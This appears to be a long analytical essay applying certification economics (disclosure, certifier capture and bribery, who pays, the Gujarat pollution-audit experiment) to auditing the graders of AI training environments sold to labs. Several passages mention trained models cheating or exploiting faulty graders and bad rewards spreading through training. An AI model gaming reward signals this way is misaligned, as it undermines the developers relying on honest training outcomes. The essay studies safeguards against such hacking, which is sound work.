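Environment vendors only partly know the quality of what they sell. They know how hard they attacked their own graders, but not how those graders will hold up in a lab's training run with an unreleased model. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies the extreme case, in which neither seller nor buyer knows the quality beforehand. The seller pays for an inspection, sees the result, and decides whether to show it. If the seller shows nothing, buyers cannot tell whether it hid a result or never ordered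 an inspection.

Certificates can be more informative when vendors don't know the quality of their own products. In the first example, where an unsold product is worth nothing to its seller, such a vendor expects an average result. It will pay up to 1/2 for an exact report if buyers assume the worst when a vendor shows no report. Every vendor then buys one, including mediocre vendors that would stay away if they knew their quality, and the certifier earns 1/2 instead of 1/8 for the same exact report.

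This changes when a vendor has a better option than selling its product at the lowest price. Asseyer and Weksler assume "common values", meaning that quality also affects what the product is worth to the seller, for instance because the seller could sell it elsewhere later. Suppose a vendor that keeps its product retains 80 per cent of its value to a lab, and an inspection costs the certifier more than 0 but less than 0.1. For exact reports, their formulas then imply that the certifier charges 0.18 and five vendors in nine pay. Three of the five find that their quality is above 0.4 and publish the result. The other two withhold theirs, so labs cannot tell them from the four that never ordered an inspection, and all six sell for 0.4.

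Labs would learn more under a coarser rule, in which the certificate gives exact quality above 0.8 and otherwise reports only "below 0.8". The certifier could then charge at most 0.1, and every vendor would buy at that fee. Vendors would gain nothing by hiding a result, because labs would know that every vendor has one and would infer low quality if it were missing. The average squared error of labs' estimates would fall from 0.053 to 0.043. Coarseness helps here because it leads the certifier to cut its fee, whereas Harbaugh and Rasmusen's coarse grades help by attracting sellers who know that they are mediocre.

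The certifier's revenue is 0.1 per vendor under both rules. It prefers exact reports only because they require four fewer inspections for every nine vendors. If inspections are cheap, as automated attacks can be, the certifier loses little by switching, and labs could probably persuade it to. Asseyer and Weksler note that in other trades a separate body already writes the standard. The International Organization for Standardization wrote the quality-management standard ISO 9001, and the large accounting firms sell certification that companies meet it. A committee like OpenEnv's could write the standard for environments, if members who sell environments did not control it.

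The paper's finding that some sellers skip inspection and others hide bad results still holds if sellers know a little about their product's quality beforehand, but the proof covers only sufficiently vague information. A vendor that has thoroughly attacked its own graders may know too much for the finding to apply.

### Who owns a bad result

Hidden results are a problem in existing markets too. In *The Ownership of Ratings*, Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada give the example of Standard & Poor's corporate governance ratings, which each company saw before deciding whether to reveal its own. They find that a company can succeed in hiding its rating only if it is sufficiently unsure of its quality when it orders the rating and outsiders cannot see that it placed the order.

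Environment vendors could easily meet both conditions. A vendor could order audits of ten products, show labs the four good reports and let the other six products appear uninspected. Competition between certifiers would not necessarily help. In the published version of the paper, Peyrache, Faure-Grimaud and Quesada (2009) conclude that competition between rating agencies leads to less information in this setting, whereas Lizzeri found that it can lead to more when sellers know their quality.

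The second condition is easier to remove. A certifier could publish the name and file hash of every product on the day it accepts the order, so that labs would notice a missing result. Some vendors would stay away for fear of a public failure. *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models certifiers that respond to this fear by limiting the stigma of rejection, so a certifier that needs vendors' business may be reluctant to publish such a list. Labs could get much of the same protection through contracts that require each vendor to hand over every audit it has ordered on the product, including audits of earlier versions.

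## When a certifier's reputation prevents capture

A certifier that publishes honest results can still be offered a bribe to publish a false one. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) uses a model to work out when the fear of losing future business is enough to make a certifier refuse a bribe it is free to take.

### A bribe today against fees tomorrow

In each period of the model, a new seller comes to market with one product. Its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows it. An honest certificate reports exact quality, costs the seller a fee p and costs the certifier c in inspection. As in the earlier fee calculation, sellers with quality above 2p buy a certificate, and the rest sell uncertified for the average price p. Capture works like this:

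1. Before inspecting anything, the certifier may offer the seller a certificate for top quality in return for a bribe.
2. A seller who would otherwise go uncertified gets p without the false certificate and 1 with it, so it will pay almost 1 − p.
3. The bribe is worth only a fraction λ of its face value to the certifier, because secret payments are awkward and often take the form of favours.
4. Buyers learn the true quality once they use the product. After one false certificate they treat all the certifier's later reports as worthless, and its income stops.

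The largest bribe is the most tempting, because if the certifier asked for a smaller one, some sellers who would have paid the honest fee would take the false certificate instead.

The certifier's immediate gain is λ(1 − p). Against this it risks its profit from later sellers. A share 1 − 2p of them certify and each brings in p − c, so a later seller is worth (1 − 2p)(p − c) on average. The weight δ says how much the certifier values income one period away. With δ = 0.9, a dollar from the next seller is worth 90 cents today, and all later sellers together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the average profit. The certifier stays honest if that sum is at least as large as its gain from the bribe, which rearranges to:

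δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

Suppose a contract is worth $1 million (scaled to 1), the fee is $300,000 (p = 0.3), an inspection costs $50,000 (c = 0.05) and a bribe keeps a tenth of its value (λ = 0.1). A seller of a poor product would pay a bribe of up to $700,000, which is worth $70,000 to the certifier. Each later seller brings an average profit of 0.4 × $250,000 = $100,000. The threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.1), or about 0.41, so even a fairly impatient certifier would refuse. If the bribe kept its full value (λ = 1), the threshold would be 0.875.

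### When buyers rarely discover the lie

These results depend on buyers always learning the true quality. Strausz notes that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory, which he does not develop. In a simple extension that is not in his paper, buyers discover a false certificate only with probability φ. The certifier's expected loss is then multiplied by φ, so φ(1 − 2p)(p − c) replaces (1 − 2p)(p − c) in the condition.

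The new threshold is easier to meet when sellers come more often, because δ is the discount factor for the time between one seller and the next. The last two columns of the table show how many products must come to market each year to meet the threshold, on the figures above, if the certifier values next year's income at 90 or 50 per cent of this year's. Sellers would buy certificates for only 40 per cent of those products.

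| Chance that buyers discover a false certificate (φ) | Lowest δ at which the certifier stays honest | Products a year, if next year's income counts for 90% | Products a year, if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 8 | 49 |

A weight of 50 per cent suits a certifier that doubts whether it, or the trade in its present form, will last another two years. At a discovery rate of 1 per cent, such a certifier needs 49 products every year. The trade's 35 or more start-ups could supply that many, since each can sell several products, but they probably couldn't supply enough for several certifiers at once.

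Delayed discovery also weakens the threat. Suppose buyers are certain to discover a lie, but only after nine more sellers have come to market. The δ needed to deter a single lie then rises from 0.41 to about 0.82. But a certifier that has lied once faces ruin whatever it does next, so it may as well sell false certificates to every willing seller until buyers find out. Including the gains from those further lies raises the threshold to about 0.89.

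Discovery of a faulty grader requires four steps. The fault has to show up in training or afterwards, the lab has to trace it to one environment, the lab has to conclude that the certifier lied, and other buyers have to hear about it. If each step has an even chance, φ is about 0.06.

Tracing the fault to a particular environment may be the hardest step. General Reasoning's Avalon-M1 run drew on 147 environments, and observing that a model cheats isn't enough to identify where it learned to. Kourabi and Patel write that labs keep records of old rollouts and use them in later stages of training, so a bad reward can affect a model that never trained in the environment. Vendors can offer little help because they often cannot see how labs use their products.

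Proving that the certifier lied is also difficult, because an honest certificate reports only what one attacker achieved on one budget. If a lab later finds an exploit, its model may have been a stronger or luckier attacker, or the certifier may have cheated, and the exploit alone doesn't show which. Strausz observes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare and takes this as a sign that certifiers usually resist, but documented cases would also be rare if capture were common and seldom discovered.

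Labs can raise φ themselves by repeating audits. If they rerun one certificate in ten on the same files, with the named attacker and budget, φ is close to 0.1 for large lies even if nothing surfaces in training. At Rajan's cost of about 30 cents a task, labs could afford to repeat the automated part of every audit. Small lies would still pass as sampling error, since a second audit that finds 5 per cent where the certificate reported 3 per cent is weak evidence of a lie. Checking the false-reject rate would again take weeks of engineers' time. Reputation is therefore likely to protect the automated results better than the expert judgements.

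The extension leaves out the opposite mistake, in which buyers blame an honest certifier. If that happens often, the certifier expects to lose its business anyway and has less reason to protect it.

### High fees, scale and the case for one certifier

A certifier that earns little from honest work loses little if it is caught lying. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the other figures stay the same. If buyers always discover a lie, a fee of about 0.062, slightly above the inspection cost of 0.05, is enough to keep the certifier honest. If they discover one lie in ten, the fee has to be at least 0.197, about four times the cost. If they discover fewer than about 8 per cent of lies, no fee will keep it honest. Labs should therefore be wary of a very cheap certificate unless they can check it.

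Strausz finds that the safest fee is even higher than the one a monopolist would choose for profit. With c at 0.05 and discovery again certain, profit is highest at a fee of 0.275, where the honesty threshold is 0.417. The threshold reaches its minimum, 0.411, at a fee of 0.311, so the difference is tiny in this example. A high fee protects honesty partly by making bribes smaller. It deters more sellers from certifying, which raises the average quality of uncertified products and so reduces what a bad seller gains from a false certificate.

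A certifier with more customers also has more to lose by lying, because it collects future profit from all of them but can take only one customer's bribe at a time. Honest certification therefore has economies of scale even when each inspection costs the same. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has half as much to lose, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.41 to 0.58. With ten equal certifiers, it would be 0.875, the same as for a single certifier whose lies buyers discover one time in ten. In Strausz's model, price competition leaves one certifier in business, charging the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it.

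This conflicts with the case for rivals, since Lizzeri found that competition can force certifiers to disclose more. The chance of discovery partly reconciles the two results. The deterrent to a dishonest certifier depends on its market share multiplied by φ, the chance that buyers catch it. A second certifier that halves the first one's business but more than doubles φ, by rerunning its audits and publishing the differences, makes honesty easier. If it raises φ from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.875 to about 0.82. A second certifier that competes only on price makes honesty harder.

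A monopoly also makes buyers' threat to abandon a dishonest certifier less believable. In Strausz's model, buyers lose nothing by leaving, because certification only shifts money between good and bad sellers. But a lab that relies on certificates to avoid ruined training runs might forgive the only firm that issues them. One main certifier, with a smaller one paid to repeat a sample of its work, seems a better compromise than either a monopoly or several certifiers of equal size.

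### Vaguer certificates and smaller bribes

The size of the bribe also depends on how much a better certificate is worth. Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* shows that a certifier can make itself harder to bribe by reporting less. In their model, sellers choose how much to invest in quality, and exact reports give the certifier its highest profit. The profit motive that explains vague certificates in Lizzeri's model therefore does not explain them here.

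One of their examples has three levels of quality, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to buyers. An exact certificate lets the owner of a worthless product gain up to 1 from a lie. A plain pass for everything above 0 sells for 0.75, the average of the two better levels, so the largest bribe falls by a quarter. Sellers invest the same amount under both rules and the certifier earns the same profit, 9/64 per period. The honesty threshold, which is the largest bribe divided by the sum of that bribe and the profit, falls from 0.88 to 0.84. (Pollrich and Wagner give 0.84 and 0.80 for this example, but those figures imply a profit of 3/16, which does not match the fee and investment they describe.)

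With only two levels of quality, a plain pass cannot hide anything useful, so the model lets the certifier add deliberate noise. The certifier gives the top grade to some good products, chosen at random, and a second grade to all other products, good and bad. Suppose a good product is worth 1, a bad one is worth nothing, and a seller must spend e²/2 for a chance e of making a good one. Under exact reports the certifier charges 0.5, only good sellers pay, and the threshold is 0.80. Under the noisy rule two thirds of good products get the top grade, and a product with the second grade is worth 0.25 because it might be good. Every seller pays a fee of 0.25, and the certifier earns the same as before. The threshold falls to 0.75 because a bad seller's product is already worth 0.25 with the second grade, so the certifier gains less by bribing that seller.

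This is an argument for an environment certifier to report, say, "fewer than 5 per cent of tasks beaten" instead of 1, 2 or 3 per cent. The model leaves out a drawback, because it assumes that buyers always notice when a bad product carries the top grade. Labs have to test for it, and a broad figure is harder to refute than a precise one. Cutting the largest bribe by a quarter helps only if the vaguer grade lowers the chance of discovery by less than a quarter. Deliberately adding noise to the grades seems especially unsuitable, since a lab that finds a sound environment in the second grade cannot tell whether it was put there at random or by mistake. Publishing exact results along with the files needed to rerun the test probably does more to keep a certifier honest.

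### When a good reputation makes matters worse

Strausz's buyers trust a certifier fully until they catch it cheating. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, assume instead that investors don't know whether a rating agency is committed to the truth or honest only when it pays. The agency's reputation is their estimate of the chance that it is committed. Reputation rises as good ratings turn out to be correct, and the fee for a good rating rises with it. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry* that a project with a bad rating never goes ahead in this model and so pays no fee, which means the agency loses money each time it honestly refuses a good rating.

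Mathis and colleagues find that concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. If those ratings become a major source of income, an opportunistic agency will sometimes be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it will inflate every rating. In that case, a long clean record would be a poor reason for labs to stop checking a certifier's work.

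This counts against the specialised certifier that Strausz's economies of scale favour. A firm that certifies only environments gets all its income from the complex product. An established security-testing company would have other business to protect, provided that it would lose that business too after a scandal over environments. A certifier can also remove part of the problem by charging the same fee for a pass and a failure, as Underwriters Laboratories did.

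In Jeon and Lovo's model, a patient monopolist can commit to truthful ratings, but an entrant cannot if it has to build a reputation by a deadline. Buyers will believe only ratings that are barely related to what the entrant knows, so they never learn how good it is. A start-up certifier with 18 months of funding is in roughly that position. The planted-flaw test suggested earlier for accreditors would let such a certifier show its skill at once.

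Their survey also describes work by Mariano in which an agency unsure of its own findings reports whatever is most likely to prove right. An environment certifier with a weak attacker might likewise pass a famous vendor despite a worrying result.

The current boom in environments also makes reputation a weaker safeguard. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* finds that rating agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom than in a recession, partly because of competition for analysts. An environment certifier would likewise have to compete with labs and vendors for engineers. The effect is weaker when good conditions are likely to last, because the agency then has more future business to protect. A certifier would therefore have the strongest reason to sacrifice accuracy for immediate profit if it expected the boom to end soon.

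### A few large labs and many young vendors

Young vendors especially need an outside certifier. Strausz also considers sellers who stay in the market and could build their own reputation for honest claims. If m sellers take turns, each waits m periods for its next sale and stays honest only if δ is at least (2/3)^(1/m). This threshold is 0.67 for a single seller and 0.988 for 35, compared with 0.41 for the certifier in the first example. The certifier has the advantage because it is involved in every sale.

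The same vendors would be tempted to pay for a passing result. Most have so few customers that a failed audit could put them out of business. A founder who expects to sell the company within a year also has little to fear from a lie that takes two years to come out.

Large vendors are a danger for another reason, which Strausz's model leaves out because each of his sellers appears only once. Suppose a vendor provides a share s of the certifier's future profit and will leave if a product fails certification. An honest certifier would lose that share, while one that lies would lose all its future profit with probability φ. Even without a bribe, the certifier has a reason to be honest only if φ is greater than s. A certifier that earns 30 per cent of its profit from one vendor and faces a 10 per cent chance of discovery would lie. Placing more value on future profit wouldn't change that, because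 both losses lie in the future. This rule overstates the danger in a long relationship, since repeated lies would raise the chance of discovery, but it still suggests that a certifier should limit how much of its income comes from any one vendor.

When there are few buyers, news of a false certificate needs to reach only a handful of labs, but those labs are rivals and prefer to keep their training methods to themselves. If five labs provide equal shares of the business, and the one that discovers a lie leaves without telling the others, the certifier loses only a fifth of its income. Even a 50 per cent chance of discovery then deters the certifier no more than a φ of 0.1. Under an exclusive contract, no other lab would use the environment and find the fault independently.

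### Capture without a bribe

Payment can take a legal form. According to Strausz, Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that certified Enron's false accounts, allegedly received lucrative additional work in return. An environment certifier could sell vendors advice on hardening their graders. If a $100,000 advisory contract costs $60,000 to carry out, the certifier keeps 40 per cent of its value, so λ is 0.4. The threshold in the first example then rises from 0.41 to 0.74, or to 0.97 if buyers discover one lie in ten.

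The United States responded to Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separates auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this separation may backfire, because it takes away income that an honest auditor would be afraid to lose. His argument applies only to consulting work that the firm would keep even if it gave unfavorable verdicts. Work that depends on a favorable verdict is a bribe, and an outsider can rarely tell the two apart. A certifier that advises a vendor also judges its own advice. Labs that audit their suppliers have this problem too, since Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic gives some new vendors tips on building environments.

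Shared investors can have the same effect without any payment. Stanciuc reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, backs the environment maker Plato. Dina names Wing VC among the investors in Bespoke Labs, and Wing VC also publishes forecasts of the environment market's growth. None of this shows that an investor has influenced anyone's assessment of a product. But if a fund owned all of a certifier and 20 per cent of a vendor, it would receive 20 cents of every dollar that a false certificate earned the vendor, so λ would be 0.2. If a vendor owned its certifier, λ would be 1. Strausz's example of this is Sony Pictures, which paid a $325,000 fine in 2002 for inventing reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper.

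Labs react to ownership when they can see it. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other labs largely stopped buying from the data company Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it. They wanted to keep their data from Meta and didn't doubt Scale's honesty, but the episode suggests that a certifier with a visible tie to one lab would quickly lose customers. A stake held through a fund is harder to notice, so labs should ask certifiers for a full list of owners.

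A certifier can also cheat alone, by charging for an inspection it doesn't do properly. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. In the first example, skipping an inspection would save the certifier $50,000, not much less than the $70,000 from a bribe, and would involve no accomplice who might later talk. AI labs can guard against this by asking for the complete record of every attack.

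A certifier's reputation does not prevent capture when the standard is weak. If vendors help write the test, as they could on OpenEnv's committee, a certifier can apply it honestly and still approve graders that a better attacker would easily beat. Its certificates would correctly state that the products met the standard, so the certifier would not risk its reputation by issuing them. A lab can find such a weakness only by attacking certified products with a stronger model or a larger budget than the standard requires.

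## Who pays the certifier

A certifier paid by vendors has a reason to please the companies it inspects. Labs could pay instead, but buyers can also want a biased result, and a certificate ordered by a buyer is less informative to the rest of the market. Credit rating agencies have been paid both ways, and a field experiment in India tested a third arrangement, in which neither side chooses the inspector.

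### The argument for charging the vendor

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares a market where the seller can order an inspection with an otherwise identical one where the buyer can. In both, the certifier first sets its price, and then the seller, who knows whether its product is good or bad, makes the buyer an offer. The party allowed to order an inspection then decides whether to do so. The result of any inspection is accurate and public. Finally, the buyer decides whether to buy.

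In the earlier lemons example, half of all tasks are sound (worth $2,000 and costing $1,400 to make) and half are weak (worth $400). Suppose now that weak tasks cost nothing to make and an inspection costs the certifier $50. As before, nobody would make sound tasks without a certifier.

If vendors order the inspections, the certifier can charge $600, the whole profit on a sound task. Vendors of sound tasks pay it and sell at $2,000. Vendors of weak tasks don't, because an inspection would expose them. Labs can therefore infer that every uncertified task is weak, even though the certifier has never inspected it, and they pay $400 for it.

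If labs order the inspections, they can't infer anything from a missing certificate, so a vendor of weak tasks can ask the price of sound ones and hope that nobody checks. Labs can't stop this by inspecting everything, because inspection is a waste of money once no vendor cheats, but if they never inspect, every vendor of weak tasks will cheat. In the model, both sides therefore act partly at random. With these figures, vendors of weak tasks ask the high price 60 per cent of the time, and labs inspect 71 per cent of the tasks offered at that price.

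| | Vendors order | Labs order |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's price per inspection | $600 | $375 |
| Tasks inspected | 50% | 57% |
| Weak tasks that labs buy at the price of sound ones | none | 9% of all tasks |
| Weak tasks that stay unsold | none | 21% of all tasks |
| Certifier's profit per task on offer | $275 | $186 |
| Total gain to vendors, labs and certifier per task | $475 | $386 |

A certifier that sells to buyers also earns the most when buyers are unsure. Stahl and Strausz find that such a certifier sets its price to keep buyers as uncertain as possible about expensive products without driving good sellers out of the market.

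With a subsidy, the total gain can be larger when labs order inspections than when sellers do. In the example, this happens if the certifier charges labs less than about $43 per inspection, slightly under its own cost. Cheap inspections let labs deter most cheating without checking every sound task. Stahl and Strausz defend consumer testing organisations on this ground. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, for example, sells its results to readers and receives €3.5 million in government subsidies, compared with sales of €39.5 million in 2012. A group of labs could provide a similar subsidy by covering a certifier's fixed costs.

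Stahl and Strausz's main real-world example is the car industry. A supplier develops a part for one manufacturer, and before production starts an independent engineering firm tests whether the part works, how often it fails and whether it meets safety standards. The supplier requests the test in about 80 per cent of cases. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2010), an earlier version of their paper, explains that part of the evidence comes from a 2007 and 2008 survey that covered every German car maker and 13 direct suppliers. The pattern fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since suppliers may request tests because manufacturers insist on them.

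Vendors often build an environment for a single customer, as suppliers do with car parts. But the argument for having sellers pay assumes that the certifier tells the truth. A part that fails on the road can expose a dishonest tester, whereas labs may never trace a bad reward to one environment. The argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Environment vendors only partly do, so a missing certificate is weaker evidence that an environment is bad. Stahl and Strausz accept that switching to buyer-pays would make sense if capture were much worse when sellers pay. The history of credit ratings provides some evidence on whether it is.

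### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The agencies originally charged investors, but in the 1970s they switched to charging bond issuers. Nobody has established why. One theory is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made issuers more eager to prove they were financially sound. Another is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying.

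Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two largest agencies rated the same bonds while being paid by different parties. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's charged issuers throughout those years, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise.

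The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million. The stronger evidence is that S&P raised ratings only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A change in S&P's methods unrelated to fees would probably have affected other bonds too.

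*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, interprets the same switch as an improvement. It finds that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies came to predict default more accurately and promptly relative to investor-paid agencies. Its proposed explanation is that agencies get more confidential information when they have a contract with the issuer. Both accounts could be partly right, since S&P may have learned more from issuers while also favouring its best customers. This argument for issuer payment is weaker for environments, because a lab can require the vendor to hand over the grader's code as a condition of sale, which lets the certifier see it without being paid by the vendor.

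Later evidence mostly supports the suspicion of bias. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) finds that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency have better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but don't default less often. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two more results. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an issuer-paid agency with those from an investor-paid one and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

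Rating agencies also seem to give each class of securities its most generous ratings when that class earns them the most, according to a study summarised by the journal Review of Finance. In 2005 complex securities brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008–2009 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities correctly, but not that the ratings themselves were accurate, because an agency that rated every security two grades too high would produce the same ranking. A correct ranking is mainly what a lab needs to choose between two vendors, but it also needs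 accurate ratings to decide whether to train on a product at all.

Investors can want inflated ratings too. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the high yield while holding less capital. A similar motive could easily arise in a lab. If a lab had promised its board to train only on certified environments, the staff who had already chosen a vendor would want that vendor to pass.

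### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer that pays for its own rating can also choose which agency to pay. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Each agency estimates quality with some random error, and the issuer publishes only the most favourable estimate. Investors who don't allow for this selection pay too much. Estimates differ more for complex securities, so the issuer gains more by collecting several.

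Environments are complex enough that honest certifiers can reach different figures, so a vendor can benefit from hiring several and publishing only the most favourable result. Suppose an attacker can hack 20 per cent of a vendor's tasks. If three honest certifiers each test 100 tasks at random, the lowest of their three figures will average about 16.6 per cent. If each tests only 25, it will average about 13 per cent. Smaller audits are therefore more useful to a vendor that plans to hide the two worst results, and they are also cheaper.

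In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model rating agencies that can lie. An issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants to publish it, so an agency that proposes a low rating risks earning nothing. Some investors trust every rating, while others recognize inflated ones. The agency inflates ratings when enough investors are trusting that the fee is worth more than the damage to its reputation. A second agency can make the outcome worse, because the issuer can then shop for the more favorable rating. They propose that issuers pay before seeing the rating, so that agencies have no reason to please them, and that agencies publish every rating they produce, so that issuers can't hide one.

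In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute that competition raised ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. So the evidence that issuers' money affects ratings is stronger than the evidence that extra competition does.

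Reforms from 2008 onward addressed parts of the problem. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. Congress also considered having an outside board assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final act only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, and they tested such a reform in their own experiment.

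### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sends the report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The written rules include safeguards that seem strict. For instance, an audit firm can't serve a plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for false reports.

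All sides knew the system worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

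1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

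Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, which showed how much its auditors had been misreporting. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors there reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit:

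| Particle readings between 75 and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 28.8 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the colleges' reports. The new system reduced that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80 per cent. It didn't end false reporting, as the 39 per cent in the table shows.

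Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the result. A certification scheme would do better to set sound rules for certifiers' pay than to rely on their good character.

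Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The size of the effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it partly reflects a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

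The experiment can't separate the effects of its four parts, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without checks leaves room for side payments, and checks achieve little if a lenient auditor can still win more clients.

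Labs could copy most of this, and repeating an audit is easier for software than for a factory, whose emissions change from day to day. The Gujarat regulator also had power over the plants, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten in the year before the experiment. Labs would need to refuse bad environments often enough for vendors to care about audit results. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and factories to find ways around the new rules.

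### Four ways to fund an environment certifier

Stahl and Strausz note that when a certificate affects the price, the seller and the buyer both have a reason to bribe the certifier, the seller for a better result and the buyer for a worse one. But the party that pays for the certification usually has the easiest way to influence the certifier, because it can offer repeat business instead of a bribe.

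| Who pays | Who could bias the result | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor, by choosing a lenient certifier or hiding bad reports | Too favourable |
| A single lab | The lab's buyers, to lower the price | Too harsh |
| | Staff who have already chosen the vendor | Too favourable |
| A pool of labs | Members that buy the product, to lower the price | Too harsh |
| | Members whose rivals buy it | Too favourable |
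| A pool, with random assignment and re-audits | Whoever writes the standard or picks the approved certifiers | Depends on who they are |
| | A vendor or lab that bribes the assigned certifier | Either, but with a higher risk of discovery |

If the vendor pays, upfront fees and compulsory publication would remove the simplest ways of shopping for a lenient certifier, but the vendor could still take its next product to a more lenient one. The vendor may also prepare the sample that the certifier tests. Stiftung Warentest used to order test products from manufacturers, found that the manufacturers had manipulated them, and now buys from ordinary shops. An environment certifier should likewise test the copy that a lab has received.

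If a single lab pays the certifier, it can use a harsh grade to bargain with the vendor. Suppose the lab is buying 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and deducts the price of every hackable one. It pays $810,000 if the certifier reports that 19 per cent are hackable, and $700,000 if the certifier reports 30 per cent. That $110,000 saving gives the lab a reason to reward a certifier for grading harshly. Vendors have a fairly strong defence, because they can make the certifier show any exploit it reports, then run it to see whether the grader accepts the wrong answer. A subtler way to get a harsh grade is to keep paying for more attempts until the price is low enough, so the contract should fix the attack budget before the audit starts.

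Excessive leniency is harder to prove than excessive harshness, since finding few exploits can mean that the environment is sound or that the certifier didn't look hard. A harsh bias worries vendors, but it is therefore easier to correct than a favourable one. The bigger problem with letting one lab pay is that the result will probably stay private. The lab gains nothing by telling rivals that an environment is good, and it may gain if they waste money on a bad one.

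If a pool of labs pays the certifier, each lab has less influence over it, but the labs are competitors. A lab might want its competitors' purchases checked badly, because a false pass could lead them to spend computing time on an environment that makes their models worse. It could weaken those checks without bribing anyone, by voting to spend the audit budget on the products it buys itself or by withholding a trick its own model had found for gaming an environment. Exclusive contracts strengthen this motive, since only one member then benefits from a careful audit of each product.

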